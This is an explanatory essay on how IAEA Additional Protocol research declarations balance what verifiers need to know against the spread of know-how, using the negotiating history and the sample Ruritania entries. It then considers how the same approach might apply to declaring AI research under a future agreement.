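# Declaring research without disclosing the know-how, in nuclear and AI agreements

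## What a research declaration is and what it must not give away

A research declaration is a statement of what research is under way, described in general terms, and where it takes place. It is made to a verifier, whoever checks compliance with an agreement. In the nuclear field, the verifier is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many governments send it such declarations under an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a state tells the IAEA and where inspectors may go. No known international agreement creates a comparable duty for research on artificial intelligence (AI), but the verifier of any agreement to limit AI development would also need to know who is working on what.

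Inspectors cannot ask about a laboratory they have never heard of, so they need a declaration of its research. But a full account, with drawings, materials and settings, would give anyone who obtained it a manual for the technology the agreement is meant to keep from spreading. A usable declaration therefore has to include enough information for inspectors to act on without enough detail for anyone to copy the work. How hard that is depends on the technology, and only the nuclear case has a track record.

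### Nuclear material and the machines that enrich it

Safeguards are the Agency's checks that nuclear material in civilian use has not gone into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material (chiefly uranium and plutonium) in its peaceful activities. As in an audit, the state reports its stocks and the facilities that hold them, and inspectors measure, monitor and compare their findings with the report. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), the system focused on material because its negotiators, who met in 1970 and 1971, saw getting the material as the main hurdle to building a bomb.

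An audit of this kind can show that a state's report is correct, meaning that everything on the list is where it should be. Showing that the list is complete is harder, and the Agency gave this little attention before 1991.

Uranium must be enriched before it can fuel most reactors or any uranium bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons designers generally want around 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can produce both, so enrichment worries inspectors more than most other steps in making fuel.

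The gas centrifuge is the enrichment machine that matters most here. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the text on which states base their own protocols, briefly describes it as a thin-walled cylinder, between 75 and 400 millimetres across, that spins upright in a vacuum. Its wall moves at 300 metres a second or more, not far below the speed of sound in air. Operators feed uranium into the cylinder as a gas. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many in a cascade, each passing richer gas to the next.

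Much of the difficulty of building a centrifuge is mechanical. The rotor, the part that spins, has to be light, very strong and finely balanced, or it will tear itself apart. Engineers can make rotors, spin them, study the failures and change the design without any uranium on site. Rosenthal and colleagues note that a working centrifuge capability would normally come after extensive rotor fabrication and mechanical testing of this sort. An inspector who audits uranium has no reason to visit such a workshop and, before the Additional Protocol, had no routine right to.

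The timing rules made matters worse. Before 1992, the standard arrangement required a state to hand over a new plant's design information only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. A government could therefore do the research, build the machines and nearly finish the plant without breaching its safeguards agreement.

### Iraq and the road to the 1997 Protocol

Iraq did much of this, and also broke its agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret weapons programme in a country that the Agency had been inspecting for years. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Tuwaitha research centre. In other buildings on the site, its scientists had separated plutonium and tested enrichment equipment. Iraq also had two undeclared facilities elsewhere, a centrifuge development centre and a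 half-built centrifuge plant. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, recalls that pre-war estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years away from having enough material for a bomb. David Kay, the Agency's deputy director of inspections, later told the US Senate that the true figure had been 12 to 18 months.

Iraq violated its safeguards agreement when it concealed nuclear material, but it had no duty to report the workshops that made and balanced centrifuge rotors, because no nuclear material was present there. It also had no firm duty yet to report the centrifuge plant at Al Furat, which was still under construction. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that this specialised work would have pointed to a hidden programme if the Agency had known of it. Knowing that somebody in Iraq was making centrifuge rotors would have been enough for inspectors to start asking questions, even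 without the rotor drawings.

A duty to declare research does not stop a determined liar, since a government willing to hide plutonium would surely have left its workshops off a list too. It does, however, make a tip easier to act on. At least one member state suspected the Iraqi site at Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the Agency could have done much even if it had heard of the suspicion a year earlier. Its only way to follow up was a "special inspection", which required a compelling case and which officials regarded as confrontational. Once research sites must be declared, an undeclared site is itself a discrepancy, and the Agency can ask about it without first having to show that a bomb programme exists.

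The Agency and its members spent five years reviewing the system. A committee open to all member states then negotiated the text of the Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Agency's Board of Governors approved it that May. Hirsch describes the aim as turning inspectors from accountants into detectives. Among other things, a state with an Additional Protocol must tell the Agency where it carries out fuel-cycle research that does not involve nuclear material, and provide "a general description" of that research. Kerr and Nikitin (2017) report in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* that by October 2017, 148 countries had signed a protocol and 129 had one in force.

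### What an entry can reveal, and to whom

A government that has to declare a workshop developing centrifuge rotors could do so at three levels of detail. The shortest entry would reveal only that rotor development takes place at a given address. A longer one would add the aim, such as a rotor that runs faster than the current one. The longest would also reveal how the work is done, including the alloy, the wall thickness and the balancing procedure. These last details are know-how, the knowledge someone else would need to reproduce the result. Know-how also includes practical skill that engineers may never have written down.

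With centrifuges, these layers are far apart. Every centrifuge engineer wants a faster rotor, so a rival who reads that a workshop is trying to build one learns almost nothing about how to do it. The aim can still reveal something, because other teams may take a respected team's commitment to an unusual approach as a sign that the approach is worth trying. In the nuclear case this leak is modest, because turning the idea into a machine still takes years of engineering.

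How much harm an entry does also depends on who reads it. The verifier needs to know that the site exists and where it is, and enough about the purpose to judge whether the work fits the rest of what the state has declared. Rival states and firms can use the aim and the method, and they may also care about bare existence, since it shows where a competitor is spending. Publication reaches everybody, including governments that never joined the agreement, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. (It also brings in outsiders who may notice that something is missing, which is no small benefit. In Iraq, inspectors found several key sites only because member states had told them where to look.)

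Information given to the verifier may reach others. The IAEA model text commits the Agency to a strict confidentiality regime, with conditions of employment for its staff and procedures for breaches. But a state may still worry about a particular inspector's nationality or where that inspector will work next. Hirsch points out that a state has three months to reject a proposed inspector and need not give a reason.

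Declared information can also leave the verifier in a second way, which is harder to prevent. When the Agency suspects a violation, it has to persuade governments. In the dispute over North Korea's plutonium in the early 1990s, the Agency's secretariat showed American satellite images of two undeclared sites to the Board of Governors, which is made up of states, and the board then demanded access to the sites. A country that declares its research should therefore expect that its rivals could see some of what it tells inspectors if a dispute becomes serious enough.

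### Two reasons to keep quiet

Governments have two different reasons for holding back detail, and the IAEA model text names both. A state may ask for managed access, a visit arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing protected information, in order to keep "proliferation sensitive information" from spreading. It may also ask for it to protect commercial secrets. (Safety and the physical security of a site are further grounds, but they concern the conduct of a visit more than the secrecy of an idea.)

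Commercial and proliferation reasons for secrecy often apply to the same fact. A rotor design can be a company's most valuable property and also help a country build a bomb. But the two reasons call for different treatment. The owner of a commercial secret can sell it, license it or show it to an inspector under a promise of confidentiality, and bears most of the loss if it leaks. Its value tends to fade as competitors catch up. A leak of proliferation-sensitive information endangers everyone else, so the owner's consent is not enough to justify disclosing it. Such information also stays sensitive for longer, because an outdated centrifuge can still enrich uranium.

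The difference also affects what an inspector can safely learn. A company can reasonably share a trade secret with an inspector who has no product to sell, but an inspector who learns how to make weapons material is a proliferation risk, however honest, because one more person now knows how.

Commercial worries mattered a good deal in the negotiations. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, all with large civilian nuclear industries, resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft and objected that the new rules would not apply to the United States. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the measures at home as fully as the country's status as a nuclear-weapon state allowed. Hirsch reads the promise partly as a signal that the United States would not use the Protocol to disadvantage foreign companies. Firms will accept a duty to disclose more easily if their competitors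 have it too, and AI companies would probably feel the same.

### The same problem in AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, over many rounds, until the model does well at its tasks. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, usually expressed as a number of arithmetic operations. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and in AI research the word covers the methods developers use to build, train and run a model. An experiment tests whether a change to such a method helps, often using a small model. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes models more capable, or cheaper to train or run.

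Compute is AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors could in principle count. Algorithms are closer to the rotor design, and they pose the same difficulty as Iraq's workshops. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, with far less compute than a leading system needs. The argument for AI research declarations is that a verifier who watched only the largest training runs could miss the research that made them possible.

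The comparison with nuclear research is weaker on how much a declaration gives away. Someone who knows the stated aim of a rotor project still needs to do a great deal of engineering to produce a working rotor. An algorithmic secret may fit in one sentence, in which case describing the aim of the research can come close to describing how the method works. Both reasons for secrecy can apply to that sentence, since a method worth a fortune to a company may also be one that governments don't want every country to have.

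No known AI agreement in force obliges its members to declare their research. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their presidents talked again in Shenzhen in November, where Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither meeting produced a published duty to declare research. Even for the incident channel, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to report to the other. Any judgment of how a research declaration might work must therefore rest on proposals, disclosure rules written for other purposes, and invented examples.

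## Why the Additional Protocol asks only for a general description

The nuclear duty to declare research comes mainly from Article 2.a.(i) of the Additional Protocol. A state must give the Agency "a general description of and information specifying the location of" certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium mining to waste treatment. The article covers research that involves no nuclear material and that the state has "funded, specifically authorized or controlled", or that someone carries out on its behalf. It opens with the same words in the protocol that the UK Government (2018) published two decades later.

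When governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, they argued mostly about how much they could know, or could compel anyone to tell them, about private research. The published history of the negotiation offers little direct support for the idea that they settled for a general description because a fuller one would have spread sensitive knowledge. If that were the reason, governments would already have found wording that solves the secrecy problem, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants AI laboratories to declare their research.

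### From "a description" to "a general description"

The fullest account is the three-volume history by Rosenthal and colleagues, whose second volume follows Article 2.a.(i) through its drafts. The US Department of Energy paid for the work, but the history reports what many countries said. This is why Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a blog post about a separate legal dispute, rates it above accounts that give only one party's view.

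The protocol went through six drafts. The IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, wrote the first three between November 1995 and May 1996. The chairman of the negotiating committee, Committee 24, wrote the other three between October 1996 and February 1997. Although the IAEA counted 61 states at the committee's first meetings in July 1996, the negotiators finished in under a year. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes this to the fairly complete draft they started with. In *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006), recorded for PNNL, a US national laboratory, the IAEA lawyer who was the protocol's main author recalled that the final text looked "remarkably like" the first draft. The research item did change, however, and the chairman's first draft introduced the word "general".

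| Version | What the state had to provide | Whose research |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1, November 1995 | "a description of the nature and location" | Anyone's, "to the extent known" to the state |
| Draft 3, May 1996 | "a description, the status and location" | Anyone's on enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment; only state-linked research on other steps |
| Draft 4, October 1996 | "a general description and location" | State-linked only; private research moves to a separate item |
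| Final text, May 1997 | "a general description of and information specifying the location" | As in Draft 4 |

Between Drafts 3 and 4, the chairman changed the level of detail required by adding "general" and dropping "status". The word "status" would presumably have required states to report how far each project had got, so dropping it may have deprived inspectors of as much information as adding "general" did. Rosenthal and colleagues describe his next round of changes as only editorial. By the final version, though, the item was no longer limited to research inside the state's own borders, so it now also covers projects that a government pays for abroad.

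### What governments objected to

Germany raised the first difficulty at a Board meeting in December 1995. It said nuclear activities were "planned, financed and implemented not by a central authority" but by many separate bodies in industry and science. Most of this work needed neither registration nor a licence. Accounting for nuclear material had not raised the same problem, because governments already regulated anyone who handled it. But a firm that spins centrifuge rotors without nuclear material in them may have no nuclear regulator. Draft 1 addressed this only with the phrase "to the extent known", and Germany asked which facts a state always had to supply and which it had to supply only if it knew them.

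To help, the secretariat proposed in Draft 3 that private firms' research would have to be declared only if it concerned enrichment, the treatment of waste containing nuclear material, or reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from used fuel. Canada still told the Board in June 1996 that it would have difficulty providing information on research that did not involve nuclear material. Japan said that governments usually could not obtain such information from the private sector or guarantee that what they did obtain was correct. It wanted governments to have a duty to make all reasonable endeavours within existing law.

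After the committee's first meetings, in July, Egypt and Slovakia each proposed dropping the requirement to report any research that did not involve nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues record no reason for either proposal. Dropping it would have reopened much of the gap that Iraq had exposed. Argentina was willing to keep private research in the declaration if it concerned enrichment or reprocessing. Japan suggested a separate paragraph for private work, under which a state would "make every reasonable effort" to report it.

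The secretariat opened the October session by pointing out that a state that joins an agreement undertakes to change its own law to fit, and cannot later use that law as an excuse. This was a fair reply, because a parliament can order firms to register their research. But such an order would have greatly extended government control over private business, which Germany and others resisted. Germany proposed that only research with government involvement should be reportable automatically. The United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research out of Article 2.a, but the chairman's Draft 4 moved all of it to a new item, 2.b.(i), and added Japan's wording, "every reasonable effort". When the committee met again in January 1997, nobody objected.

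During the negotiation, Bruno Pellaud, the Agency's deputy director general for safeguards, reported in the *IAEA Bulletin* (1996) that some governments doubted whether they could supply information about places without nuclear material, where their authority might be quite limited. He expected the main burden of the new measures to fall on state authorities, since the operator of a nuclear site already knows what happens there.

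The dispute over private research explains why there are two items, but it explains much less well why Article 2.a.(i) asks for a *general* description. After the split, that item covered only research linked to the state, and a government can find out about a project that it funds or controls. If the word "general" was there because governments might not know the details, only the item on private research would have needed it, but Draft 4 used it in both. The chairman may have chosen the phrase to suit private research and kept it in both items when he split the original one, but that is a guess.

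### The evidence for a secrecy motive

The negotiators cared about secrecy. Rockwood told PNNL's interviewers that without something on confidentiality there would have been no Additional Protocol. The secretariat had anticipated the problem in May 1996, when it sent the Board an annotated outline of the proposed declaration, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint. The outline warned that a state might consider some of the information "commercially or technically sensitive". The secretariat promised that the Agency would protect whatever it received, under the confidentiality duty that already applied to safeguards information, but did not suggest that states should write less. The promise would have been pointless if the secretariat had expected every declaration to be too vague to need protecting.

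In the recorded objections to the research item, nobody argued that a description would help somebody build a centrifuge. The closest remark was about a related item on future plans. In March 1996, Thailand asked that descriptions of planned research not violate "the sovereign rights of states", but it never explained what it meant.

Commercial worries are better documented, though they were seldom about research. Pellaud was responding partly to an information paper from one country's nuclear industry. The complaints he quoted from it concerned the effort of collecting information, interference with running plants, extra staff, and the risk that a trivial inconsistency would discredit an operator. He mentioned commercial secrets only briefly, noting that the proposals already recognised that operators might need to impose constraints to keep information confidential. Gerald Clark, giving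 the industry's view in the same issue of the *Bulletin*, put its collective running costs for safeguards at around $100 million a year and asked that any new arrangements not weigh unduly on countries with a good record. According to Pellaud, the industry representatives whom the Agency consulted mainly wanted to know how they would benefit. The industry thus complained more about expense and disruption than about leaks. But these firms ran plants that already held nuclear material, so their complaints are only indirect evidence about an item on research that involves no such material.

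The choice of which private research to report also sits awkwardly with a secrecy motive. Enrichment and reprocessing are the steps where a leak would do most to help a bomb programme, so a negotiator whose main concern was to keep dangerous knowledge off paper would have been most cautious there. The committee instead kept those two subjects in the item on private research, together with the treatment of certain wastes containing plutonium or other weapons-usable material. It left out firms' work on reactor design and fuel fabrication. The standard of detail is also the same for every subject: a state owes a general description of its enrichment research and a general description of its research on fuel fabrication. (This is suggestive at most. A government could want to hear about every enrichment project and still not want anyone to write much about it.)

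The chairman also added the word "general" to items other than the one on research. One of these lets the Agency ask about activities at places near a nuclear site that might be serving it, such as an ordinary machine shop. Draft 3 had required "a description" of these activities, and the final text requires "a general description". Rosenthal and colleagues treat the chairman's changes to that item as editorial. Similarly, "plans" for developing the fuel cycle became "general plans". The word therefore seems intended more to lighten the whole declaration than to protect laboratories.

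### Cost, and what the Agency wanted to know

The secretariat gave a reason for limiting detail, though it applied to the declaration as a whole. It wrote in the outline that the information it wanted was "far from including all details" of a state's nuclear activities and struck "a reasonable balance" between the benefits of having more information and the costs of regularly providing and using it. Those costs would fall on states, which would have to update their declarations every year, and on the Agency, which would have to read them. The secretariat also said that it did not want to burden states with excessive or irrelevant requests and would not ask them for information beyond their reach.

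The Agency's planned uses for the research entries did not require much detail either. It wanted the entries to show the direction of a state's nuclear programme, and to let it check whether the declared research was consistent with the state's other nuclear activities, exports and imports. For example, a rotor laboratory would stand out in a country with no plans for enrichment, whatever alloy the laboratory used. The secretariat expected to learn more by asking states, and called their clarifications and explanations "an essential contribution". Pellaud likewise wrote in the *Bulletin* that the Agency would mostly assess the new information in its own offices and question the state when necessary.

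From the start, the secretariat also excluded theoretical and basic science, as well as research on medical and agricultural uses, health effects and better maintenance. It wanted work on developing the processes themselves, where that work could lead to producing nuclear material and the intended use was clearly nuclear. Even accelerators, which can be used to make plutonium, mattered only if they could produce grams of fissile material a year.

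The outline accompanied Draft 3, which still asked for "a description", and the chairman added "general" five months later. So the secretariat's reasoning explains why no draft asked for drawings or test results, but not why the chairman thought the extra word was necessary.

The most likely reason is that negotiators wanted to reduce the burden of reporting, as they did elsewhere in the text. In the first volume of their history, Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that governments found common ground only by reducing the impact and cost of the new measures. One of their main examples is the reporting of factories that make specified nuclear equipment. The secretariat had wanted each factory's annual production and approximate capacity. The final text requires only the "scale of operations", and the committee's only agreement about that phrase was that the figures need not be precise. Rosenthal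 and colleagues do not list the research item among their examples, so it is an inference that the same reason applies to it.

Secrecy may still have been a motive. The official records of Committee 24 are summaries that omit the private talks in which delegates often dealt with the hardest points. A delegate who feared for his country's centrifuge designs might well have preferred to say so in private. The second volume of the history by Rosenthal and colleagues covers the disputes over legal authority and private research in detail but gives no reason for the word "general". The third volume goes through the Protocol article by article and is the natural place to look for an explicit one.

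The general wording protects know-how, whatever the chairman intended, because a state can comply without revealing a design. But Article 2.a.(i) is weak evidence that governments once worked out how much a research description can safely reveal, since, as far as the record shows, they never discussed the question.

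## Writing a nuclear research entry

The Additional Protocol does not define "a general description", so an official declaring a laboratory has to look elsewhere to learn how much to write. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004, Services Series No. 11) gives the fullest answer. It explains each column of the form and provides sample entries for Ruritania, an invented country with many nuclear activities.

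These guidelines are advice, and only the Protocol binds a state. A government that omits something on the IAEA's list still complies with its agreement if its declaration remains a general description. Even so, the IAEA reported that, with minor exceptions, every state that had sent declarations before 2004 had used the guidelines, which first appeared in 1997. The first edition's guidance on research did little more than repeat the Protocol's words, and states and the IAEA had learned from experience that this was not enough.

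Later guidance does not change the standard. In its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the IAEA covers the research declaration in a few lines, asking for a description of the research, its objective, who is doing it and where. The 2004 guidelines already included all of these. The IAEA still offers the 2004 edition on its website.

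### An address that inspectors can find

The research form has six columns. Two are for bookkeeping (an entry number and cross-references to other entries) and one is for optional comments. The other three are for the fuel cycle stage, the location and the general description.

The state chooses the stage from seven areas: conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (small assemblies for experiments with chain reactions), reprocessing, and the processing of certain wastes. Research counts only if it is "specifically related" to developing a process or system in one of these areas, which leaves out basic science.

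The location column must give the name and address of the organisation doing the work, even if the state also names a parent organisation. The address must be precise enough for the Agency to locate the laboratory relative to other declared places, and to state exactly where its inspectors are going when it gives notice of a visit. If a street address is ambiguous, the state must add geographic coordinates. If the laboratory is on a nuclear site, the entry should refer to the separate declaration that describes the building. A project that runs in three places needs three entries, even when one is abroad. For example, Ruritania declares a study of waste strategies at a nuclear centre in another invented country, Uratopia, because Ruritanian specialists take part.

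The IAEA is much stricter about where research happens than about how it works. This suits both sides, because inspectors need the exact address most, and it reveals no know-how.

### Seven elements and one laser project

The IAEA wants the third column to contain a description "at the programme or project level". The description must be clear about the work, the time frame and the objectives, but details are "not required or needed". The guidelines list seven things to include, which the table shows beside Ruritania's entry for the first phase of a laser enrichment project.

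| What the IAEA asks for | What Ruritania's entry gives |
|---|---|
| Title | RAPA Isotope Separation, Phase I |
| Project number | RA-01-12 |
| Link to the state | Private money, but a government laboratory does the work |
| Brief account of the work | A study of whether a molecular laser method, which the University of Ruritania developed for stable isotopes, could be adapted to uranium |
| Objectives and progress | To study the use of two commercially available laser systems; work is just beginning and should finish at the end of 2003 |
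| Intended application | Uranium enrichment |
| Foreign partners | None named |

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are isotopes, or forms of the same element, and they absorb slightly different colours of light. A precisely tuned laser can therefore act on one isotope and leave the other almost untouched, and a further step then separates them. In a molecular method the laser acts on molecules that contain the element, and in an atomic method it acts on single atoms in a vapour. A method for separating stable isotopes, which are not radioactive, need not have anything to do with bombs.

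This entry shows which family of techniques Ruritania is considering. The location column lists building RA-18 of a named nuclear site. The project is a feasibility study that has barely started and has a little over two years to run. It uses lasers that anyone can buy, so the Agency has no reason to expect Ruritania to be building special lasers for it.

Someone who wanted to copy the project would learn much less and would still have to do the whole study. The entry does not identify the two lasers or give their wavelengths, and it contains no equipment design or results. There could hardly be results at this stage, but the following year's update contains none either.

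Even an entry at the right level of detail can contain a clue that its author didn't consider sensitive. In Ruritania's entry, the words most useful to a rival are probably those that credit the method to the University of Ruritania. Universities publish, so a competent reader could look up the work on stable isotopes and start from there. None of the seven elements requires the origin of a method, and Ruritania could have left it out without making the entry less clear.

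Another Ruritanian entry shows how a state can identify a technical problem without giving away the solution. It describes a private firm, Central Laser Research, that is developing lasers for the atomic method and determining the best frequencies for exciting the uranium. The entry discloses that the frequencies matter, which any specialist already knows, but does not list them.

### Too vague and too revealing

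The standard is easier to see next to entries that miss it. The following one is invented, and it errs on the side of vagueness:

> **Stage:** Enrichment. **Location:** Ruritania Technology Group, Pointsmore. **Description:** Various studies of advanced laser applications are in progress.

An inspector could not find the laboratory from this entry, because Pointsmore is a town and the group may have a dozen buildings there. The entry has no project number, so nobody could tell next year whether the same work was continuing. It also gives no objective or end date, so the Agency would struggle to identify any inconsistency in it. The Agency could ask for clarification, but it would first have to request information that the form should already have contained.

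A second invented entry has the opposite fault. "XX" stands for the figures that a real one would contain:

> **Stage:** Enrichment. **Location:** Advanced Projects Agency, 23 Main Avenue, Pointsmore, building RA-18. **Description:** Project RA-01-12. The team has rejected laser A and now runs laser B at XX nanometres, with the gas at XX degrees. The attached drawing shows the separation cell. Run 37, with a substitute for uranium, gave a separation factor of XX.

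The figures and the drawing are know-how. The remark about laser A is also valuable, because a rival who reads it can avoid trying that laser. But none of this helps the Agency judge whether the project fits Ruritania's declared programme. The Agency needs the purpose, stage and schedule of the work to do that, and this entry omits the schedule.

An engineer could easily write the second entry in good faith, because engineers describe work by explaining how it is done. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) describes how the work is divided in the IAEA's reporting software. Specialists at each location draft the technical entries and need to know little about the Protocol, while a national authority reviews and assembles them. The specialist therefore knows what is secret but may not know how little the Agency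 requires. Worked examples like Ruritania's help both the specialist and the official, who may know the requirements but not which details are secret.

### What updates add

If a project has changed by the time of the annual update, the IAEA wants a complete new entry that refers back to the old one. If the state sends nothing about a project, the Agency assumes that the old entry still holds. When a project stops, the state should therefore report it one last time, as terminated, rather than leave it out.

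The second phase of Ruritania's laser project, at the laboratory's headquarters, is to estimate enrichment costs and design small-scale test equipment. The first declaration, in October 2001, said this phase would be completed by the end of 2002. That was a little odd, since the first phase, which was to establish whether the lasers were suitable, would run for a year after that. The update of May 2002 extended the second phase to December 2003 and widened the work from two laser systems to all those on the market that might suit uranium.

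A reader who compares the first entry with the update can see that the schedule has slipped by a year and that the search for a laser has broadened. The update does not include the reason for the broader search. Perhaps neither of the first two lasers looked good enough, or perhaps the sponsors wanted a more thorough comparison.

Ruritania's other declarations add more:

- The description of building RA-18 shows that the laser laboratory shares it with a centrifuge workshop. In October 2001 the laboratory leased about a third of the building's 1,070 square metres. By the following May it leased half, and Ruritania reported that its work had expanded.
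- Ruritania's ten-year plan includes laboratory-scale tests of the laser method between 2003 and 2006, if the first two phases go well.
- An export declaration from August 2001 lists three copper-vapour lasers from a manufacturer at 27 Main Avenue, Pointsmore, two numbers along from the laboratory's headquarters on the odd side of the street. A reader might guess, possibly wrongly, that one of the lasers under study comes from there.

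Together these show that the project is growing, running late and heading for experiments. Each entry is coarse, and Ruritania has still not disclosed a wavelength or a design, but it has disclosed how the project is progressing. A competitor might value that information, and nobody could have learned it from the first entry. A government that wants to control what it reveals therefore has to review its declarations as a set, as well as checking each new entry against the guidelines.

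Updates can also lead a state to disclose technical findings, because a state that reports a delay will want to explain it. Another of Ruritania's projects is a computer program that simulates how reactor fuel burns. The first entry gave only its purpose and a completion date of June 2003. In the update, Ruritania explained that the team had found some of the nuclear data it needed to be too uncertain, and that the sponsors had approved a separate study to fill the gap. The main project would now last until 2006. For a reactor program this disclosure is harmless, and it helps the Agency understand why the work will take about twice as long as planned. The same detail about an enrichment process could show a rival which part is hard. If Ruritania had written only "Extended to 2006 for technical reasons", it would have disclosed less, but the Agency would probably have sent a letter.

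### British and American forms

The laboratory usually submits its entry to the IAEA through a national authority. Each authority has its own form, and these forms differ in how they control detail.

In Britain this is the job of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, Britain declares only research that it carries out with or for a non-nuclear-weapon state, or that is otherwise relevant to one. ONR's *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations* (2025) add two elements to the IAEA's seven. The first is the project's timescale. The IAEA wants the time frame to be clear, and its examples usually give completion dates, but its list has no separate item for dates. The second is whether the work uses nuclear material and, if so, roughly how much. This is necessary because Britain's version of the research article also covers work with nuclear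 material.

ONR reuses the IAEA's example of a Ruritanian laser project but moves it to an invented English address. It adds the name of a foreign partner, a mention of gram quantities of natural uranium and a warning that inspectors will need managed access. The entry is longer than the IAEA's version but reveals no more about how to do the work.

The example also seems to contain a drafting error. In the first entry, the team finished studying the two lasers at the end of 2021, but in the update a year later, the same study is only just beginning. Either entry would pass on its own, but in a real declaration, an inspector who compared the two would have to ask which was true.

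To protect confidentiality, the British instructions require laboratories to put a security marking on sensitive information. ONR commits an offence if it discloses what they have sent, except in circumstances listed in the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000. ONR does not tell laboratories to write less about commercially valuable projects.

The American forms limit detail by their layout. The Department of Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a draft *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* in 2008, with one form for research that involves the government and another for private research. The laboratory ticks boxes for the fuel cycle stage and the level of the project, from theoretical analysis to prototype. For enrichment, it also ticks a technique, such as gas centrifuge or laser. An engineer who ticks "laser" and "feasibility study" conveys much of what Ruritania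 needed a paragraph to explain. The fixed categories leave no opportunity to say too much, and they also make it hard to be vague by accident.

The forms then have fields for start and end dates, the building (with room numbers if necessary), the sponsors and collaborators, and brief statements of the work and its objective. One sample objective in the *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* is to design "the most efficient product scoop", the part that draws enriched gas out of a centrifuge. This is more specific than anything in the Ruritanian entries because it names the component the team is trying to improve, but it does not reveal the scoop's shape.

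Kovacic and colleagues note that the American protocol copies the model text but adds a right to exclude information of national security significance, which the United States can use for its most sensitive work. A country without nuclear weapons that signs the model text has no such right, so it has to protect a sensitive project through the wording of the entry and the conditions of any visit.

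Research entries do not take a laboratory very long to write. The American agencies expected about 129 organisations to spend a total of 3,357 hours a year, or about 26 hours each, on all their Protocol reports, including those on research.

### When the Agency finds out

A state must send its first declaration within 180 days of its protocol's entry into force. The declaration describes the state's research as it stood on a date the state chooses within that period. Ruritania's protocol took effect on 30 April 2001, so its first research declaration was due by 27 October. After the first declaration, a state must send an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year.

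Suppose a laboratory in a country with an established protocol starts a project on 1 January 2027. The project belongs in the update for 2027, which the government need not send until 15 May 2028, so the Agency may not learn of it for sixteen and a half months. Much of the delay comes from waiting for the year to end. Under the national timetables, an American site would report the project to its government by 31 January 2028 and a British laboratory by the end of February, and the government would then have until May to check and combine the entries. A project that starts on 31 December would be reported within four and a half months. If projects start evenly through the year and governments use all the time they have, the average delay is about ten and a half months.

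The IAEA may get earlier warning from the ten-year plan, which should include research that the responsible authorities have already approved. Governments can also send updates early, which the IAEA encourages, partly so that less data arrives at once on 15 May. But a firm that starts research outside any official plan can follow the rules and remain unknown to the IAEA for well over a year. If its project runs from January to November, the first report may arrive more than five months after the work ends.

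This delay is tolerable for most fuel-cycle research. Ruritania's feasibility study was due to take about 27 months, and it was only the first step towards a laboratory test. If the study had started in January and gone unreported for as long as the rules allow, the Agency would still have learned of it more than ten months before it was due to end.

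## What inspectors can do with a coarse entry

The Agency can work with an entry as coarse as the one for Ruritania's laser study, because the state has made a claim that other evidence may contradict. A state that lists a project under Article 2.a.(i), for example, also claims that the project uses no nuclear material. An inspector can test this without knowing how the laser works, by wiping a wall and sending the cloth to a laboratory that looks for uranium particles.

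### From an entry to a question

Under its 2004 guidelines, the IAEA uses the information that states declare to confirm that nobody is hiding undeclared work inside the declared programme, to provide a baseline for comparison with other information, and to plan its own activities. It compares the information first with the state's other declarations and its imports and exports, then with outside information. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists environmental samples, commercial satellite images, trade data and open publications among the agency's sources.

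Suppose Uratopia reports exporting a system for vaporising uranium metal to Ruritania. Such systems are on the Protocol's list of equipment whose export states must report every quarter, so the Agency may learn of this one long before the next annual research update. Ruritania has declared a feasibility study of the molecular laser method, which does not use uranium metal vapour. It has also declared a private firm's work on lasers for the atomic method. That firm might want the system, but its entry covers only the lasers, and the import suggests that somebody intends to work with uranium. The Agency can ask Ruritania to confirm the import, and then ask who has the system and why.

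The comparison depends on one technical word in each entry, "molecular" in one and "atomic" in the other. If both entries had read only "advanced laser applications", the import would have matched either, and nobody would have had a reason to ask about it.

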